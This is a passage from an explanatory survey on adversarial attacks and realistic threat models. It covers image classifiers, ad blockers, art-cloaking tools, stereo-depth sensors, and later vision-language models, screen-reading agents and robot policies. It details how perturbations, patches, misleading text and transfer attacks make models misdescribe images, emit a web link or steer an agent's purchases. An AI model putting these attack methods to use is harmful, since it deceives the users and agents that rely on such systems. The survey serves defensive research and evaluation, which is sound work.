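Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes would have to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Subtle changes often help an attacker deny having done anything or go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a more visible one or start from a different image.

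Gilmer's group also reviewed the examples that defence papers commonly give. The best known is an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The group responded with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking a sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. A subtle attack might last longer, because a few odd marks are harder to notice and repair than a fallen sign. But an attacker could get that advantage by making the marks look like ordinary graffiti, without keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

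Other examples have similar problems. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the fraud fails as soon as a bank clerk compares the picture with the transaction. If a traffic camera misreads a licence plate, the driver named on the ticket can contest it, and a person will then look at the photograph. Someone avoiding tickets would do better with a spray or fake mud that makes the plate unreadable to people as well. At a guarded checkpoint, a mask that fools both the camera and the guard is better than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

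### The test set attack

In the simplest attack in the paper, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to this, because the defended models still misclassify some clean test images. Defences that lower accuracy on clean images make the attack easier.

Of the CIFAR-10 models compared earlier, MeanSparse has 93.6% clean accuracy, so an attacker drawing random test images needs about 16 (1/0.064) on average to find an error. The best undefended model has 99.5% accuracy, so the same attacker needs about 200. The ranking would reverse for an attacker who can run PGD on the model's weights, because almost any image will work against the undefended model, while MeanSparse withstands the attack on about three images in four.

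People without technical knowledge carry out something like the test set attack. Gilmer's group collected pictures that users of the phone app "Not Hotdog" had posted because the app wrongly detected a hot dog or missed one. Some were plain photographs of objects such as a granola bar or a traffic cone, and one showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

### Changing the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, which had withstood many attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. They imagined someone trying to post an abusive picture of a person without a filter blocking it. The picture must still clearly show the victim, but the attacker can change everything else. To represent this with MNIST, they required an altered digit to remain clearly the same digit.

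Their attack left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. It could change the remaining background pixels by any amount, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the network still gave the right answer. The median number of tries was six. If every line had the same chance of success, that chance would be between 11% and 13%. Drawing random lines required no gradients, weights or training data.

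The original claim covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so these results don't contradict it. But they show that robustness within that limit is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. Raising the limit wouldn't help, because a norm ball large enough to contain the altered images would also contain images of other digits.

### Goodfellow's dissent

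Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM and is one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with part of it. His co-authors argue that if nobody knows what attackers will do, a model that makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. They conclude that a defence that raises test error should count as making the system less secure. Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and carry over to other models.

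Goodfellow uses FGSM as an example. It produces a single point for each image, so all its outputs together take up no volume in the space of possible images. Yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all those points, and an attacker can generate them directly. Goodfellow would choose between clean and robust accuracy by estimating how often an attacker will be present. The paper reproduces a chart in which logit pairing breaks even when an attacker is present 7.1% of the time.

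Goodfellow seems right that a count of random errors can't measure the danger from someone who searches for them. His co-authors' view is more convincing when the attackers are amateurs with a few tries each, as with the hot dog app. On either view, we have to describe the attackers before we can say which model is more secure.

### Ad blocking, where small changes make sense

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answer the paper directly with the case of ad blocking, where they consider the usual threat model "entirely appropriate". Most ad blockers recognise advertisements by web addresses and page code. Publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook, for example, repeatedly disguised the code behind its "Sponsored" label. Newer "perceptual" blockers instead identify ads by how they appear on the screen, as a person would.

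A perceptual ad blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising company can download it and study its weights. The company can take its time preparing an attack, while the blocker has to respond almost instantly. The starting image is also fixed, because the company has to show its client's advertisement and can't keep trying new ones until the blocker misses one. The user should not notice the change to the image.

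Tramèr and colleagues defeated all seven of the visual ad detectors they attacked, which included neural networks and older image-matching methods. Detectors that examine a screenshot of the whole page were the hardest to attack, because an advertiser controls only part of the page. For these detectors, they designed a single perturbation that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. In another attack, one Facebook user posts an altered picture next to someone else's post, and the ad blocker hides the other person's innocent post.

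This example meets most of the conditions that Gilmer's group found missing. The visibility limit fits least well, because an advertisement with a faint texture across it still works. The example also depends on which blockers people use, because disguising the page's code is easier than running PGD while blockers still read that code.

### Cloaks for artwork

Some artists add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures and have good reason to keep the changes faint. Anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can train an existing image generator on them to copy the artist's style. Glaze, a free program released in March 2023, alters a picture so that the generator's internal representation of it resembles a different style. NightShade, a related tool, is meant to make the generator associate the picture with the wrong concepts. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded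 the two tools almost nine million times by 2025.

The perturbations closely resemble those in earlier sections. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, two tools similar to Glaze, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Glaze instead limits LPIPS, the learned distance that Laidlaw's group used for training.

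The artist is at a disadvantage because they must fix the perturbation before putting a picture online, and a forger can then choose the model, the training program and any clean-up method. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that this makes it hard to protect against future methods, and that an artist's older, unprotected pictures can still be copied.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. They found that switching to a different standard training program weakened Glaze's protection, even with no attempt to get around it. One of their most effective methods adds a little random noise to the picture and then runs a standard upscaler, a program that enlarges images. The upscaler was trained on noisy images, so it removes the noise and much of the perturbation with it. An earlier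 evaluation had compressed the picture as a JPEG before upscaling it, which worked badly because the upscaler magnified the compression marks.

Paid online workers then compared the resulting copies with ones made from unprotected art. Hönig's group concluded that a forger could easily bypass all three tools. The group used online workers because most of the artists it approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that these workers missed, but the workers are more like the customers an artist could lose. The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study.

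A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public availability of these tools to build *LightShed*. Anyone can run the tools on as many pictures as they like, which produces plenty of examples for training a model to recognise the perturbations. LightShed detects whether a picture has a perturbation, estimates it and removes it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the removal as x − δ̂, where x is the protected picture and δ̂ is the estimated perturbation. LightShed detected 99.98% of NightShade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also works against Glaze.

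Cloaking is a real use for faint perturbations, but millions of downloads of cloaking tools don't show that cloaking works. The usual robustness test lets the attacker perturb the image after the model is fixed, whereas someone cloaking an image must perturb it first, and the model's developer can then adapt.

### Evidence from working systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. The search is now several years old, and it could have missed attacks because victims may never learn how an attacker fooled a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited the 2023 work for the lack of evidence of such attacks.

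Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. The team examined 100 evasive pages more closely and found tricks that had been known for decades.

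The study looked at pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss an attack that made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the team writes, "We cannot prove it (yet)". But the pages do show that attackers evade a working detector with methods simpler than PGD. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, also describes adversarial phishing pages in actual use, so adversarial examples in the broad sense of the term are common.

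A 2021 contest gives an idea of what skilled people do when they can't see a model's weights. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation method. Counting only queries would make the winner's attack look easier, although it may have taken the team much more time.

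Models also rarely work alone. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The filter also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker can't easily tell which change worked. A robust accuracy score for the deep-learning model measures only one of these layers.

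### How much access attackers have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to the model itself and could also submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the model, as in a black-box attack.

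The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
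| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% of respondents didn't answer. Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set their limit in that range. AutoAttack's Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per image, which at most 24% of respondents would allow. The random-line attack, which fooled the MNIST network in a median of six tries, would often fit within even the tightest limits.

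Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often gives the attacker too much access, though every kind of attack they studied was possible somewhere. The 4.1% may also understate the risk, because respondents could report only access they knew about, and the answers cover only outsiders, not employees or clients. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as the surrogate for a transfer attack without querying the company's model.

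Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that reviewers accept unrealistic attacks while expecting defences to be almost perfect. Two of them had worked on a well-known attack that used stickers on stop signs. Their main example is an attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. One version assumes that a doctor or nurse knows about 30% of the week's record accesses, or 24,749. They estimate that one person would observe about 140, based on the average number of patients a doctor sees. The attacker would also need the detector's weights, and a member of staff who could get those could probably bypass the detector altogether.

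One suggested defense is to watch for the many unusual queries that attackers send while preparing an attack. This is sensible for a model behind a company's own server, but it does nothing to protect an ad blocker that the attacker can run at home. It also does little against a transfer attack, which the attacker can prepare without querying the target.

### From pixels to objects

An attacker who wants to fool a camera usually can't edit the image file, so the perturbation has to survive printing, lighting, distance, and the camera's noise and image processing. In 2016, Kurakin's group printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Many of the photographs still fooled the classifier, which shows that small perturbations can survive a camera in favourable conditions.

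Adversarial perturbations don't always work after the image is photographed or the perturbation is moved to another image. In a demonstration by the security practitioner Mathis Hammel, a classifier labelled an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 50 with 99.9% confidence when given the image file directly. It labelled a phone photograph of the same altered image "stop" with 97.6% confidence. The attack also failed when the perturbation was applied to a picture of the sign in another pose. This is only one example, but a small shift can easily disrupt a fine pattern. If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε at every pixel, moving it by one pixel reverses the change at every pixel, whereas the same movement reverses only one pixel in ten if the pattern alternates in bands ten pixels wide.

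Athalye's group dealt with changing viewpoints by averaging over them. Their method, expectation over transformation, is the one that later broke defences with random components. In place of the loss on one image, it maximises

E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ],

where t is a random change of angle, distance or lighting, and E is the average over such changes. Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 6 from straight ahead but lowers it by 1 from each side, while another raises it by 2 from all three directions. Ordinary PGD on the front view prefers the pattern that scores 6. Averaging gives that pattern 1.33 and the steadier one 2, so the attack chooses the pattern that works from every side.

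Patterns that work under many conditions tend to be large and visible. The stop sign attack of 2017, by Evtimov, Eykholt and others, used stickers that anyone could see. Gilmer and colleagues call these signs far from subtle, and point out that covering the sign with a picture of another one would take less effort. An adversarial patch is a printed picture that an attacker can place in many different scenes. The altered image is

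x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p,

where p is the patch and the mask m is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can choose any printable colours inside the mask and can't change anything outside it.

A norm ball typically allows a tiny change everywhere in the image, whereas a patch makes a large change in one area. A patch that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image changes about 7,500 values. If each changes by half its range, the ℓ2 distance from the original image is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. The largest ℓ2 distance within the standard ℓ∞ ball for ImageNet is only 6.09. An ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of changed values, is closer to a patch attack, but it lets an attacker scatter the changes over the sky and the road as well as the sign.

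Attackers can also interfere with the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on the scene, such as patches and projected light, from attacks on the camera, such as stickers on the lens or extra optical parts. It examines scratches on the lens, which affect every picture the camera takes. Their effect varies with the scene, so a fixed perturbation added to the image doesn't describe it well.

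### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some recent physical attacks don't rely on misclassification. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes how repeated patterns mislead vehicles that judge distance with two cameras.

A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift is called the disparity, d. The distance is

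Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels, B = 0.3 metres and d = 30 pixels, the object is 10 metres away. Now suppose its surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. A point matches equally well at disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. If the system picks the wrong match, the object seems farther away or closer than it is.

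The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem close enough to trigger automatic braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested their work with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The university's announcement doesn't give the attack's success rate. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

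*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern had almost no effect, with a predicted distance of 7.1 metres against a true 7, so it optimises the intervals in the pattern. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) instead searches over visible features such as repeated blocks and sharp edges, because patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between models. It tested the patterns with a small ground vehicle that drove up to them. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a camouflage texture, and reports missed obstacles and faulty route planning when a complete driving system processes the images.

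The Florida researchers changed the conventional algorithms to detect repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and they also modified the AI models. This addresses the cause of the error, whether the stripes come from an attacker or a fence. Training a stereo model against changes of 8/255 would not remove the ambiguity, because the stripes match in several positions.

### Matching the threat model to the system

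*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it's unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples. Before choosing a test, someone responsible for a system can work through these questions:

1. **What does the attacker want?** Name the person, the gain and the exact error that produces it. If any wrong label will do, run an untargeted attack. If people will review the result, the attack may have to fool them too.
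2. **What access does the attacker have?** Find out whether outsiders can get the weights or a similar public model, how many inputs they can submit, and what they see in reply. Ask whether the attacker or the defender can respond last.
3. **What limits the input?** Ask who chooses the starting image, what it must still show, who will look at it, and whether the attacker can edit the file or only the scene.
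4. **What would be easier?** Include ordinary errors, crude edits, and ways around the model altogether. Count the attacker's time as well as queries and computing.

The answers lead to quite different tests:

| System | Attacker's access | Limit on the input | Easier route | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blocker in a browser | the weights | the advertisement must still look good | disguise the page's code, if the blocker reads it | white-box PGD on the advertisement, across many pages |
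| Filter for illegal streams | uploads | viewers must still enjoy the video | crop it or film a screen | cropped, bordered and refilmed copies |
| Road-sign camera | the sign itself | the change must work from a moving car | cover the sign or knock it over | missing and covered signs, then stickers from many angles |
| Cloak for artwork | the published picture and a choice of training methods | the cloaked picture must still look right to its audience | add noise and upscale | several clean-up methods and training programs |

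A rough calculation can also show which weakness to fix first. Suppose a site's filter misses 2% of banned pictures, and the site closes an account whenever the filter catches one. An attacker who tries a new picture from a new account each time will need 50 accounts on average to get one through. If cropping, which requires no gradients, raises the miss rate to 20%, the average drops to five accounts. At a dollar per account, the cost falls from $50 to $5. Training on cropped pictures, or making new accounts harder to open, would probably help this site more than raising the filter's robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

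## Applying the attacks to vision-language models and agents

A vision-language model, which some papers call a multimodal large language model (MLLM), takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Most of these models have an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The small connector converts the embeddings into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can still run PGD inside an ℓ∞ ball, but the output is text rather than a label from a fixed list, so the attack needs a different loss and a different test of success.

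### Two ways to define the loss

An attacker who has the weights can pick an answer and make it more likely. If the answer consists of the words w₁ to w_K, the attacker minimises

−Σ log p(w_k | question, earlier words, x + δ), summed over k.

The loss for a target phrase is a classifier's cross-entropy summed over the phrase's words. If the model gives the words of "a red bus" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. An attack that raises each word's probability to 0.9 increases the phrase's probability to 0.73 and reduces its loss to 0.32.

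The other common loss uses only the encoder f. The attacker chooses a second picture t, which shows what the model should report, and minimises

1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(t)).

The loss is smallest when the two embeddings point the same way. If the encoder gives a cat photograph the embedding (1, 0) and a bus photograph (0, 1), a perturbation that moves the cat photograph's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) raises its cosine similarity with the bus embedding from 0 to 0.8. The language model then receives an embedding closer to the bus's than to the cat's original one, and describes a bus.

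Companies keep their encoders secret, but good public ones exist. An attacker can mount a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on several public encoders at once and sending the perturbed image to a closed model.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that, with white-box access, a radius of 4/255 or less is enough for targeted changes of meaning, but it did not test whether the perturbations transfer or survive re-encoding of the image. Open models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) paired random images and tried to make small models mistake one for the other. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger radii, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision.

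### Making closed models misdescribe pictures

Most studies of commercial models follow the same procedure. The researchers perturb a source picture towards an unrelated target picture, usually within an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, and ask the commercial model to describe the result. The same model also describes the target, and GPT-4o scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold.

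*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of pictures and a threshold of 0.5. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used 100 pairs and a looser threshold of 0.3. Neither attack in the table queried the closed model while computing the perturbation.

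| Model | Jia and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 55.7% to 61.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | – |

These rates are high for an attacker who sees nothing of the target model. Two older attacks in Jia's comparison succeeded less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4o evidently rarely counts unrelated descriptions as a match. Letting the target model reason for longer doesn't reliably protect it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 81% of the time on OpenAI's o3. When they also used 121 queries per image to probe the target, success on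 the three models in the table rose by only four to six percentage points.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Jia's group tested in August 2026. All three companies have since released newer models. Earlier work used the same radius on older models. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0.

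The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, M-Attack scored 30.9% in Jia's tests and 81% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 42.5% and 9% respectively. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's looser threshold could explain their higher score on Gemini, but not their lower score on Claude. The two teams also used different encoders, images and prompts. A different attack, from *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), succeeded at most 20% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini at a radius of 16 levels.

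Success rates depend just as much on how success is measured. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also chose three keywords for each target picture. Without querying GPT-5, their attack got it to mention or imply at least one keyword in 88% of cases, but all three in only 19%. The model usually picks up something from the target picture but misses much of the scene.

Success also falls quickly at smaller radii. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

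| ℓ∞ radius | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

In the visibility test described earlier, people flagged 42% of the images made by the newer M-Attack at 16/255, so people often notice the change at the radius where these attacks work well.

### Why other goals transfer badly

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models. Images optimised to get past the safeguards of one or more models worked on those models but hardly ever on others, unless the other model was nearly identical to one that had been attacked. A tight limit on the size of the perturbation can't explain this failure, because the researchers didn't impose one.

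The researchers suspect that the connector, which links the image encoder to the language model, kept the attacks from transferring. Attacks didn't transfer even between two models with the same encoder and initial weights when one model's connector was first trained alone and the other's was trained together with the language model from the start. This result fits a simple explanation of why transfer might depend on the attack's goal. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, a for how much the image looks like a bus and b for a pattern that photographs almost never contain. Every useful model must learn to say "bus" when a is high. Nothing in training fixes what b does, so raising b might make an arbitrary sentence more likely in one model and less likely in another. An attack on the wording of an answer can exploit b, while an attack that imitates a real bus photograph has to raise a.

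Schaeffer's group also suggest that their attacks fail to transfer because the attacker has too much freedom. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, or about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. Attacking eight models together took no more steps than attacking one, as if the image had room for a separate solution to each. But this freedom can't fully explain the failure, because misdescription attacks transfer even though a 224-pixel image at 16/255 still allows up to 33 levels per value, or about 10 to the power of 229,000 images. The real target picture probably restricts these attacks more than the radius does. They also have to work on several encoders, and in Jia's case under changes of brightness and colour. Without these changes, average success on a sample of 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

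Schaeffer and colleagues say that better optimisation might have changed their result. Nobody has yet tested both attack goals with the same models, radius and optimiser. Such a test would separate the effect of the goal from that of the method.

### Robust encoders and what they cost

Because so many models share CLIP, one robust version of it could protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the encoder to minimise

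max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²,

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. The embedding of an attacked image must stay close to the original embedding of the clean one. The loss needs no labels, and because clean embeddings hardly move, an existing model can use the new encoder without retraining its connector or language model.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to match attacked images with the names of ImageNet classes. This training can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also controls only an embedding's direction, while many vision-language models use its length too.

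Schlarmann's group tested both methods in LLaVA-1.5. The table averages two captioning scores, which can exceed 100, and two question-answering accuracies.

| Encoder (training radius) | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Robust CLIP (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Robust CLIP (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

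Fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. With the encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy on general questions dropped from 74.5% to 68.3%. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures dropped by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%, which would matter most for an agent that reads screens.

By the break-even calculation used earlier for classifiers, the encoder trained at 2/255 has a better average score than the standard encoder only if attackers alter more than 21% of images. For the encoder trained at 4/255, the threshold is 31%. But a targeted attack can do more harm than a poor caption. In one example, changing a photograph of a busy street by at most 4/255 made LLaVA answer with a web link. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 withstood all the targeted attacks in the tests, and most studies of closed models use a radius four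 times as large.

More adversarial training helps a good deal. Delta2, a version of LLaVA that McDonald and colleagues tested, had adversarial training both when its encoder first learned from web data and when the whole model learned to follow instructions. It averages 61.5 on the same four tasks under attack. A PGD attack got Delta2 to call a football a cube only by giving the ball visible corners.

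Filtering the image before the model sees it takes less computation but protects less. On the sample of 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered average attack success on six closed models from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%, and the best of six filters lowered it to 58.7%. Without a filter, all three attacks in this test scored about ten percentage points higher than on the full 1,000 pairs, so the sample was probably easier to attack. Filtering would probably reduce success less if the attacker included the filter in the optimisation.

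### Agents that read screens

A screen-reading agent uses a screenshot to choose where to click or what to type. An outside attacker usually controls only part of the screen, such as an advertisement or a product photograph, and the browser may rescale or compress that part.

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) tested an attack that alters an image of a website to raise a model's uncertainty about the next word, with the aim of making its answers useless. When the attacker had the model's weights, changing pixel values by 0.01 (about 2.5 of 255 levels) was enough to raise uncertainty, and a patch covering about 9% of the image tripled it. Without the weights, small changes to pixel values failed, and the closed models described the website accurately. When the attack could change pixels by any amount, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, o3 and Amazon's Nova Pro described things that weren't there, and Grok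 4 refused to answer.

The attack used basic PGD, so the newer methods for making models misdescribe images might do better at small radii. But a site owner who wants to keep agents out doesn't need a small radius, because the image can be conspicuous.

Someone who wants an agent to buy the wrong product has more reason to be discreet, and can try repeatedly. If each altered picture had the 28.3% chance of success measured at 8/255, and the chances were independent, five pictures would give the attacker an 81% chance of at least one success. This estimate is generous to the attacker, because a wrong description doesn't always lead to a wrong click.

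### Models that steer robots

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, outputs seven numbers, each chosen from 256 values. Six control the motion of the robot's hand and one controls its grip. PGD can attack this model almost as it would a classifier, except that there are seven labels to change instead of one.

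*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) uses ℓ∞ PGD at 2/255 to 16/255 as its main attack and describes a 2024 result by Wang's group as "now-standard". In that result, PGD at 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 95% to under 5%.

Tai's own experiments measured changes in the outputs on recorded demonstrations, without letting the robot complete the task. The attack moved the seven numbers by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.72 at 2/255 and 0.92 at 16/255, so most of the change appears at the smallest radius. Tai compares these distances with the ordinary variation in a single number, a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.19. This exaggerates the effect, because changing each of the seven numbers by only 0.16 already gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.42.

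The title refers to a theorem that limits the sum of a policy's capability and its robustness, both measured as information. The proof holds for any policy, but the limit is very high. At 4/255 it averages 4,959 units, of which OpenVLA uses about eight. A limit this high doesn't force a tradeoff between capability and robustness. The practical tradeoff appears in the experiments Tai cites, in which adversarial fine-tuning typically recovered 10% to 50% of the lost robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 5% to 15%.

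A norm-bounded attack on a robot also assumes an odd attacker. Changing every pixel of every frame by up to 16 levels requires access to the robot's software between the camera and the model, and anyone with that access could probably send false commands to the motors. An attacker in the same room would have to use objects, patches or light, which change the image by more than the norm bound allows.

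### When a change has to stay hidden

A small radius is best justified when an attacker posts a picture, a user passes it to a model, and the model misleads the user. The user sees the picture and might reject one that looked tampered with. Schlarmann's group describes this kind of attack, in which altered pictures spread on the web to defraud or misinform people.

Small perturbations are most useful to an attacker when a person sees the picture but can't check the model's answer. The false link is one example, and a product photograph that shoppers see while an agent compares prices could be another. If the user looks at a cat and the model describes a bus, the user can tell that something is wrong. When an agent works unattended, nobody sees the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the perturbation.

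An attacker may also be able to mislead a model with visible words. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" on it. This attack requires no gradients or surrogate model, and the words can look natural on a sign, a package or a web page. Models that read text well may be more vulnerable to it. A test that limits perturbations to 16/255 doesn't cover this attack unless the tester adds images with misleading text.

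### Problems without a clear bound

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the field has moved from norm-bounded attacks to problems that are harder to define, solve and measure. With language models, researchers almost always allow any input, and an attack may count as successful if it produces a "harmful" answer, which people judge differently. Without a bounded set of inputs, it is also hard to certify robustness or train against attacks systematically.

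Measurements of attack success can also be unreliable. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and it can make mistakes or be fooled by the attack itself. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, because it would already have blocked every answer the judge counts as a successful attack. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so two studies that name the same model may have tested different versions. That could explain some of the disagreement over M-Attack.

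Attacks on image descriptions still limit the perturbation to a fixed radius, so two laboratories can agree on what the attacker may do, but they can no longer measure success by simply counting wrong labels. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against people on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement. That supports the judge's scores, but it doesn't settle whether one matching keyword or three should count as success.

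Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problems are harder because the field is finally studying the real ones, and that others think preventing one kind of output in every context is conceptually simpler than getting every label right. They accept loosely defined attacks as evidence when the harm is clear and immediate, but recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm ball for scientific progress. They note that even the norm-ball problem remains unsolved after a decade.
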